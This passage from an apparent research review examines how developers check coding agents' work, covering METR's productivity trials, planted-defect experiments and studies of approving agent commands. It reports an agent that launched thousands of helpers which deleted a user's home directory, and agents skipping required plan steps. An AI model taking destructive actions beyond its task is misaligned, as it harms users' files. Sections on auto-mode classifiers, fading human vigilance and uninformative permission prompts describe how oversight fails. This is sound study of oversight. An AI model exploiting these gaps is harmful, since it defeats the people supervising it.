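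Some developers now use plans to justify much longer runs. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, in which one developer reported that a well-structured plan let agents work "for days without interruption" and produce clean code. People whose long runs went badly may be less willing to post about them, so such reports can't show how often the approach works.

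A good plan prevents mistakes that the developer can foresee. In the billing task, the developer can write in the plan that months have different lengths, that past invoices must not change, and that the agent may edit only the billing files. A plan also helps keep decisions consistent. A participant in the Microsoft study left an agent alone on a project. The agent made an important technical decision in one part, then forgot it and decided differently hours later.

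But a plan can't cover requirements that the developer hasn't thought of or written down. A participant in Park and colleagues' study said that agents fill gaps in a plan by guessing, and that developers see the guesses only during review. Some of the missing information is known only to colleagues. Many developers also work out what they want as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified tasks fully at the start and refined their requests later.

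Agents don't always follow even a complete plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan was to find the fault, write a test that reproduced it, fix the code and check the fix. Agents using GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped agents fix more bugs, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with none.

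These results weaken the case for reading the plan instead of the code. They don't show how often today's agents depart from a design their developer approved, because they come from general procedures given to models that are no longer the strongest available. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) similarly notes that agents' pull requests still need substantial human revision because they don't follow project conventions.

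An agent can also make an ordinary mistake while following the plan. Suppose the plan correctly says to refund the unused days of a 31-day month, but the agent counts the last day of service as unused. The customer in the earlier example then gets $34 back instead of $32. A developer who reads only the plan will not see the error.

The developer can guard against this by writing the expected answer, $32, into a test before the agent starts. That test doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation, so it can replace some of the reading. But it covers only the cases the developer thought to include, so a customer who pays annually might still get the wrong refund.

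Developers can also turn parts of a plan into rules that software enforces. A permission setting can block edits outside the billing files, whereas a written instruction only asks the agent to stay within them. The difference matters most for dangerous actions. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that started several thousand helper agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. In the follow-up survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits through permissions, isolated environments and explicit human approval instead of prompts.

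Some people have little choice but to rely on such controls. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal software training and kept control by approving plans, trying out changes and authorising releases. These studies don't measure how many mistakes planning prevents or how much code reading it can safely replace. Park and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether more effort on the plan reduces later corrections.

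## Trials that timed developers with and without AI

Interviews and short observation sessions rely heavily on what developers say about their work, but timed trials measure some of that work directly. Researchers allow AI on some tasks, forbid it on others, and compare how long the tasks take. The best-known trial is METR's, in which developers misjudged how AI had affected their speed. METR also measured how long they spent reviewing AI's output.

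### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. The developers received $150 an hour.

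Each developer listed real bugs, features and other tasks they wanted to work on, ideally of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, nearly always by a simulated coin flip. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, when AI was allowed, and had to work without generative AI otherwise. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

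The developers did most of this work in February and March 2025. When they used AI, it was usually Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that could edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet as the model. They used the agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, so the trial is only partly a test of coding agents.

The developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. Some earlier studies counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

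For each task, developers noted how long they actively worked before opening a pull request and how long they spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed it, excluding time spent waiting for the review. For tasks with screen recordings, the researchers compared these times with the length of the recordings. AI slowed developers down by 24% according to their own times and by 25% according to the recordings.

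Across all the tasks, AI made the work take 19% longer. The table applies the main figures to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate or measurement | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers thought AI had saved them 20 minutes, but it had added 19 minutes to their work. They gave this estimate once, in an exit survey about all their tasks, so it reflects a general impression rather than a judgement of each task.

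### How firm the result is

A plain comparison of averages would have exaggerated the slowdown. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that takes difficulty into account:

log(T) = α + β × AI + δ × log(F) + ε

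T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. ε is the variation the forecast doesn't explain. The researchers estimated α, β and δ from the data, and β gives the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, AI multiplies the time by e^β. A β of about 0.17 gives a multiplier of 1.19, or 19% more time.

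The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the 100-minute task could plausibly have taken anywhere from 102 to 139 minutes. The size of the slowdown is therefore very uncertain, and the interval only just excludes no slowdown at all. The developers' estimate of 80 minutes is far outside the interval, so the evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

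The researchers also checked whether flaws in the study might have produced the result. About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so they used averages for the time that later changes would have taken. Even when they assumed an hour of later changes for the unreviewed tasks in one group and none in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. In 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, they found three cases of a developer using it anyway. The study had only 16 developers, and the researchers could not hide from them which tasks allowed AI.

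### How much time went on checking

To find out how developers spent their time, METR had people watch 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of all the hours worked, and label what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. Reading AI's output and cleaning it up had separate labels. After Becker and colleagues removed faulty recordings, 84 hours remained, covering 74 tasks, and developers could use AI on 44 of them.

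On those 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. On the 119-minute task, that would be about 11 minutes. They spent another 4% waiting for AI to respond.

The 9% is only a partial measure of checking. It includes time spent repairing code but leaves out running tests and trying the program by hand. The labellers had a separate category for looking through diffs in Git, the system that records changes. They started with the shorter recordings, so long tasks are underrepresented.

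Other figures suggest the developers were demanding. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. After rejecting a change, some tried another prompt and others gave up on AI for that task. One reported wasting at least an hour before discarding the AI's changes and writing the code by hand. All 16 said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes.

In METR's exit survey, 12 of the 16 developers (75%) said they typically read every line of the AI code they used. The other options were skimming the code and checking only its output. The 75% is higher than the 52% who reported careful review in the survey by Wu and colleagues. But METR's participants were maintaining projects they knew very well, a colleague usually reviewed their work, and they were recording their screens.

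The trial can't confirm the 75% figure. Nobody paired reading time with the number of lines read, so 11 minutes could mean a careful reading of a short change or a quick look at a long one. Frequent rejection fits careful reading, but a developer can also reject a change because the program crashes.

AI probably gave both the developers and their colleagues more code to read. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compared the pull requests of ten participants who had completed some tasks with AI allowed and others without it. The pull requests added roughly 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. The original paper measured lines per hour that the work was forecast to take and found 47% more code with AI, though chance could explain that difference.

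If the central estimate is right, a change that would have been 100 lines long becomes 183. At 18 seconds a line, the reviewer needs 55 minutes instead of 30. METR's 19% figure would not include those extra 25 minutes, because METR timed the developer who did the task and not the colleague who reviewed it.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, such as which odd-looking line of code an older version still depends on. Developers who believed AI was saving them time also had no reason to stop using it.

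These causes don't apply everywhere. The researchers say their results are consistent with AI saving developers a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they warn against concluding that AI slows down most developers.

Inexperience may also have contributed. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the others. The researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use, but one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to work faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer admitted misreporting their experience, which was actually over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down, and adding their tasks to the experienced group cut its apparent 25% speedup to roughly zero. Kwa attributes the developers' misjudgement of their speed partly to inexperience with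 AI. If so, the problem would be smaller among people who now use agents all day.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. Developers earned $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

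METR (2026) gives these estimates, to which the last column applies the same 100-minute task:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 119 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 82 minutes |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 96 minutes |

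The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time with AI to saving it. But both of the newer intervals include zero effect, and METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit because of which developers and tasks were missing from the trial.

More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

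An invented example shows how withheld tasks distort the result. A developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and halves the time for the other four, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

An outside reanalysis found some support for this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can tell roughly where AI will help, the tasks they hold back are probably the ones where it helps most.

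Recording time had also become harder. In the first trial, developers mostly worked on one task at a time, but by late 2025 some would start an agent and work on something unrelated until it finished. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes writing a request, the agent runs for 40 minutes, and the developer then spends 15 minutes reading the diff. The task takes 60 minutes by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer running three agents would have to keep track of these short stretches of work all day.

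METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. The gaps also limit what the data can show about checking, because the developers most likely to refuse to take part are those who rely on agents most heavily, and their reviewing would be the most useful to measure.

### Estimates without a comparison group

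Because developers are reluctant to give up AI, METR has tried other, cheaper methods. In one, a researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff ran in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and the researcher divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent.

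The time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit. The transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code, including some they wouldn't otherwise have done. The model's estimates of working time also tended to be higher than people's own. When several staff members estimated their own savings, every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts.

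The method undercounts the time developers spend checking the agent's work, and it misses more the longer they read without typing. It counts a ten-minute period as working time only if the person typed a message to the agent during it. Suppose a developer sends a request at 10:02, reads the resulting diff from 10:12 to 10:38 and then types a reply. The method counts only the periods starting at 10:00 and 10:30, a total of 20 minutes, although the work took 36. If the task would have taken two hours by hand, the method gives a sixfold time saving when the real one is 3.3-fold.

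The person with the largest saving also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 active main agents, compared with 1.5 or fewer for everyone else. The saving may be real, but it may also partly reflect extra tasks of little value. The transcripts don't show whether this person checked each agent's work as closely as a colleague running one agent would.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents' estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much, such as building an interactive dashboard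 for data they could have read in a table.

METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

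Respondents also estimated, in retrospect, that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the results could both be right, but the discrepancy is a reason not to take the respondents' later figures at face value.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice about six kinds of development work. By the second survey, 82% thought they spent less time writing code. On average, respondents thought they were saving time on every task except reviewing. One said they had been far more cautious and had checked facts more six months earlier. Another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure.

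A rise in output can therefore add much more to reviewers' work than to the value produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024, and Kwa tried to estimate how much more research they were producing. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with that, a standard economic model gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times as much research. If the new code is also 1.83 times as wordy, a more detailed version of the model gives roughly twice as much. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

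Anyone who wanted to read all the code would have eight times as much to read, whatever the right figure for research output. Kwa also suggests that researchers who produce code fast enough will have no time to read any of it, and that this could make the code even longer.

### Later trials

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that compared two AI models and had no group working without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

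This design avoids the refusals that spoiled the second trial, and because everyone does the same task, developers can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most. It measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, so its result can't be compared with the 19% slowdown. The task's outcome is also easy to measure, because a script's running time shows whether the work succeeded, whereas the refund feature from the earlier example could run without errors and still pay customers the wrong amount.

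Two other experiments from 2026 kept a comparison group that worked without AI. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 participants used AI assistants and 14 didn't, with a limit of 25 minutes. The group with AI completed more of every part of the task and rated its own performance higher. Their impression that they had done well was broadly correct, but the comparison group was small, and AI had already done well on short set exercises in earlier studies.

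The other experiment took place at a company that programs industrial robots. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) timed four engineers on two days, eight weeks apart. Each engineer worked half of each day with an agent and half without, and the order switched on the second day. The tasks came from real projects, and the team's leader judged whether the results worked and how good they were.

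The agent didn't make the engineers faster or their programs better, except on one task that required highly repetitive code. Results with the agent improved by the second day, after the engineers had practised and the researchers had given the agent the robot language's manual. Experience with AI mattered more for success than experience with robots.

Because customers' code was confidential, the agent ran on the company's own server with an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, which is much weaker than the best models available in 2026. The trial included only four engineers, so its result is weak evidence about other companies. But it does point to a problem with checking, because these engineers normally judge a program by watching a simulated robot carry it out, and they missed that visual feedback when they worked with the agent.

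The evidence on speed is still mixed. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that AI assistants can support productivity, but that no simple conclusion holds in every setting. It also found that productivity studies mostly measure time, output and the code itself. Those measures can show that a developer finished sooner, but not whether they checked the work.

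### What the misjudgement says about self-reported review

METR's first trial is a good reason to doubt developers' accounts of how they work with AI. The participants were experts in their own code and had just done the work, yet they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Survey respondents who say they review carefully are usually summing up months of work from memory.

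The times the developers noted for each task, however, agreed with the recordings. Their forecasts also had some value, since tasks they expected to take longer generally did, and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the biggest savings. But they misjudged how their times compared with how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which they never saw.

This kind of error is more likely with some survey questions than others. Developers can say from memory whether they opened yesterday's diff, but to say whether they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, they have to make a comparison, much as METR's participants did. Judging how many mistakes they catch is harder still, and the experiments in the next section test that kind of confidence directly.

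It isn't clear why the developers felt faster. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Others noticed no difference in effort. If ease misleads people about speed, it might also mislead them about how thoroughly they have read something, but the trial didn't test that.

The trial also didn't show that the developers checked badly. They rejected more than half of what AI offered, and their colleagues found little extra to criticize. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes making changes after review when AI had been allowed and 9 minutes when it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues saw no sign that the pull requests were of lower quality. But they didn't plant mistakes or count the ones that got through, so the trial doesn't measure what share of mistakes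 the developers caught.

The slowdown is specific to the tools of early 2025. The developers mostly used an assistant in their editor on tasks that took an hour or two, and its models were far weaker than today's. The 9% of time spent reviewing and cleaning up is out of date for the same reason. Suppose a newer agent cut the rest of the 119-minute task from 108 minutes to 20, and the developer still spent 11 minutes on its output. The share spent on review and cleanup would rise from 9% to 35%, even though the developer was no more careful.

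In that example the whole task takes 31 minutes. A developer who glanced at the diff for one minute and merged it would finish in 21, and in a trial that recorded only the total time, the ten minutes of skipped checking would look like a further gain from AI. In METR's first trial, strict reviewers made it hard to save time that way. In the second, some developers said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Some of the time saved with newer agents may therefore come from checking less. To find out how much, researchers would have to time the checking separately and count the mistakes left in the merged code.

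## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Surveys, interviews and METR's timed trials couldn't provide a catch rate, but experiments with planted mistakes can.

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study predates coding agents, and its assistant ran on an early OpenAI coding model, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

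### Silent defects in six programming tasks

Dissanayake and colleagues ran the most detailed of the newer experiments. Their 36 participants, most of whom described themselves as intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short Python tasks in a laboratory. In each task, the participant asked an agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before they could hand in the code, it had to pass automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

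Each participant received correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code had a defect that the checks missed. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

In one task, much like the refund example, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, the code returned $50 instead of zero. A participant could find the defect by trying such a case or by reading the code, but not necessarily by rerunning the example in the task description.

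The researchers measured three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how participants rated their own evaluation of the agent's work, from 1 to 5, for confidence and for thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as rereading the requirements or running their own tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect, so its average across the tasks is a catch rate.

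Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, while only one of 12 fixed a defect in a function that merged overlapping class times. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the function merged a class ending at 10:00 with another starting at 10:00. The same participants might have caught 10% or 70% of a different mix of defects, so 39% isn't a general estimate of how many mistakes developers catch.

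### Where the checking went wrong

Few participants simply handed in the code once the checks passed. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some further checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far it got:

| Stage the participant reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
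| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by less targeted routes, which brings the total to 28.

Most losses came between the first two stages. Many participants reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Neither action tests anything specific, though both take time and look like checking. In five cases, a participant ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the output meant.

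The catch rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants did extra checking about equally often in both halves but recognised far more of the defects in the second. One participant, who had expected the first three solutions to pass, concluded that the questions might contain a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The improvement suggests that people can learn to choose their checks better, although developers at work rarely get such quick and complete feedback on what they missed.

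The typing records also show that careful checking is hard to recognise from outside. Participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses. A system that measured attention by keystrokes would have scored them lower when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart rate with a watch, but neither measure reliably distinguished the defects people fixed from those they missed.

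### Confidence and time

People who missed a defect were usually confident that the code met every requirement, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.30 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. Participants' confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed after they saw their first results. A manager would therefore have learned very little by asking developers whether they were sure about a change.

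Their ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally gave high ratings didn't generally check more than people who gave low ones. Survey questions about careful review have the same problem because they compare different people. The participants also gave their ratings after the task, and someone who has just found a defect has good reason to feel thorough.

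Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference overstates how much extra checking it takes to catch a defect, because participants who found one then had to fix it and test the fix.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) avoided that complication by asking people only to judge code. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions, which are lines of code that specify something that must be true of a function's result. An assertion for the refund function might require that a refund never exceed the monthly price. Some researchers have proposed that developers review assertions instead of reading all the code an AI system writes.

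Each participant judged ten assertions, about half of them wrong. The wrong ones were mistakes that OpenAI's models had made, which makes them more realistic than faults a researcher invents. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

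People took 123 seconds on average to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Nobody had to repair anything, so the extra 26 seconds went on judging the assertion. This supports the idea that finding a mistake takes longer than overlooking it, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 10.8 and 5.8 minutes.

Kaufman and Murali also tested whether an AI-written explanation helped. Even an accurate explanation didn't significantly improve people's judgements. When the explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people made more mistakes than with an accurate one and were more confident than with no explanation. Coding agents usually finish with a summary of what they did, and an incomplete summary could similarly mislead a developer who relies on it.

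Programming skill seemed to help in the silent-defect experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced, and Kaufman and Murali found no link between experience and accuracy in their larger sample. Neither experiment found that people with more experience with AI tools caught more mistakes.

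### How long a warning lasts

*Looks Fine to Me* found that a visible failure made no overall difference to how often people caught the agent's later silent defects, although the researchers had expected it to make people more suspicious. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a set of three tasks, and 40% of those that came after it.

The timing may still matter. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after the visible failure, but one of 11 that came after an intervening task with correct code. Such an effect would fit older research on automation, in which people monitored a reliable system less closely, and would mean that a single success was enough to restore participants' trust.

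The evidence for such a quick change is weak. Only six people contributed the 11 cases with a correct task in between, and 12 people contributed the other 24. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), though it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups' catches, 12 and one, add up to 13 out of 35 (37%), but the pooled figure of 40% implies 14.

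Another weakness of the comparison is that each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both halves of the experiment. By the second half, everybody had seen the agent fail visibly, including the people whose silent defect counted as coming "before" the failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and recommend larger studies that vary only the timing of the warning.

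### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A much larger experiment tested how people approve an agent's actions rather than how they review its code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

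The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier in auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and that people stopped six that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
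| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People mostly failed to catch the commands that the classifier missed. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it let through. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have stopped about 16 of those 116. Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

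People also became less vigilant over a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is plausible, because earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues shows that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor chose the timing at random. If the timing wasn't random, fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones, and they would have been more likely to miss the command at any point in the session.

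### How far the tester study reaches

With more than a thousand testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The greater doubt is whether developers at work would behave like these testers, who had no files, customers or passwords of their own to lose. Some may have correctly reasoned that a command in a disposable test environment couldn't hurt anyone.

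Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in this experiment. A fair test needs that figure, because a classifier that blocked every command would stop 100% of the dangerous ones and still be useless. Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands either, so outsiders can't judge whether they suited its classifier, which it designed to block destructive actions.

The company chose the commands, the setting and the comparison, and it had a product decision to justify because it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The counts may still be accurate, and the low catch rate fits the very high approval rates in Claude Code's usage data. The same announcement advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

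People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that handled email, purchases and files. Over a simulated day, the agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions and stopped the other 60%. In another group, where an AI model reviewed the actions, the share stopped was about 54%.

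A third group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting something, but stopped only 40% of the overreach. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. That sent most decisions back to them, and they approved most of the actions that exceeded their request.

The 60% and the 13.6% come from very different tests. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts written in plain language, seven of which had problems, while Anthropic's testers might see dozens of routine commands before the dangerous one. Also, an action outside the user's request is not always dangerous. The share of problems people catch probably depends heavily on how rare the problems are and how clearly the prompt describes them.

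Permission prompts for coding agents often give developers too little information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever instructions the file contains, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still have no basis for a decision.

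### Accepting code by reflex

People can also approve code almost automatically while they write it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 55 students in a university programming course. They used a code completion tool that proposed one line at a time and inserted it when they pressed Tab. The researchers had the tool occasionally propose a line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as subtracting one from a counter when the student needed to add one. Students failed this attention check if they accepted the line and didn't immediately change it.

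Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key failed more of the checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the students ranked in the same order on both measures. Part of this correlation is automatic, since someone who accepts every suggestion will also accept the planted ones. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting failed fewer checks, but that correlation was much weaker (−0.26).

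Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well a student's finished program worked. Students could accept a bad line, see the program fail and correct the line later, and Hutchison and colleagues suspect that some did. This works when running the program exposes the mistake, but running it doesn't expose a silent defect. The researchers don't report the average share of checks that students failed, so we don't have a catch rate from this experiment. It also tested beginners accepting single lines, which is a much smaller decision than approving an agent's whole change.

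### What people understand of the code they accept

A developer who doesn't understand a piece of code is less likely to see what is wrong with it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested understanding without planting any mistakes. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, and they could accept or reject its changes. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

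The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. The students then answered questions about their own code, which they could no longer see except for short extracts:

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
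| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

On the second question, the agent group scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. But that question measures memory, and people naturally remember what they typed themselves. The last question comes closest to code review, because a reviewer has to work out what a change will do. The groups scored about the same on it, though Balepur and colleagues suggest that questions of that kind may have been too easy. Students who had used the agent were much worse at explaining what their own code was for (third row), which is the clearest warning for code review.

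The students next had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Both groups now had only the chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the other, but they were extending more complete programs. The researchers estimate that this better starting point raised the agent group's score by about 18 percentage points and that weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. These estimates come from a statistical model, and the experiment didn't vary understanding separately from the tool.

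How the students reviewed the agent's changes also seemed to affect their comprehension. Seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. But the groups were tiny, and the students who accepted changes file by file had also scored higher on a programming quiz beforehand. Some students said they didn't need to read the changes because they could see the game working.

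Students were fairly good at judging their own understanding, since those who said they understood their code tended to score higher. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could not tell when they had missed a particular defect. The two results are compatible because a student can notice that they don't understand a page of code, but someone who overlooks one wrong symbol in familiar-looking code notices nothing unusual. Most students still preferred the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. A newer agent would probably finish such a game with even less involvement from the student.

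### Rare mistakes and other people's code

Experiments with planted mistakes can't show how often real agents make mistakes, because researchers decide how many to plant and need plenty to get enough data. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent's first version was wrong in four of every six tasks. Participants who expect frequent mistakes will probably check more carefully than a developer whose agent has been right all week.

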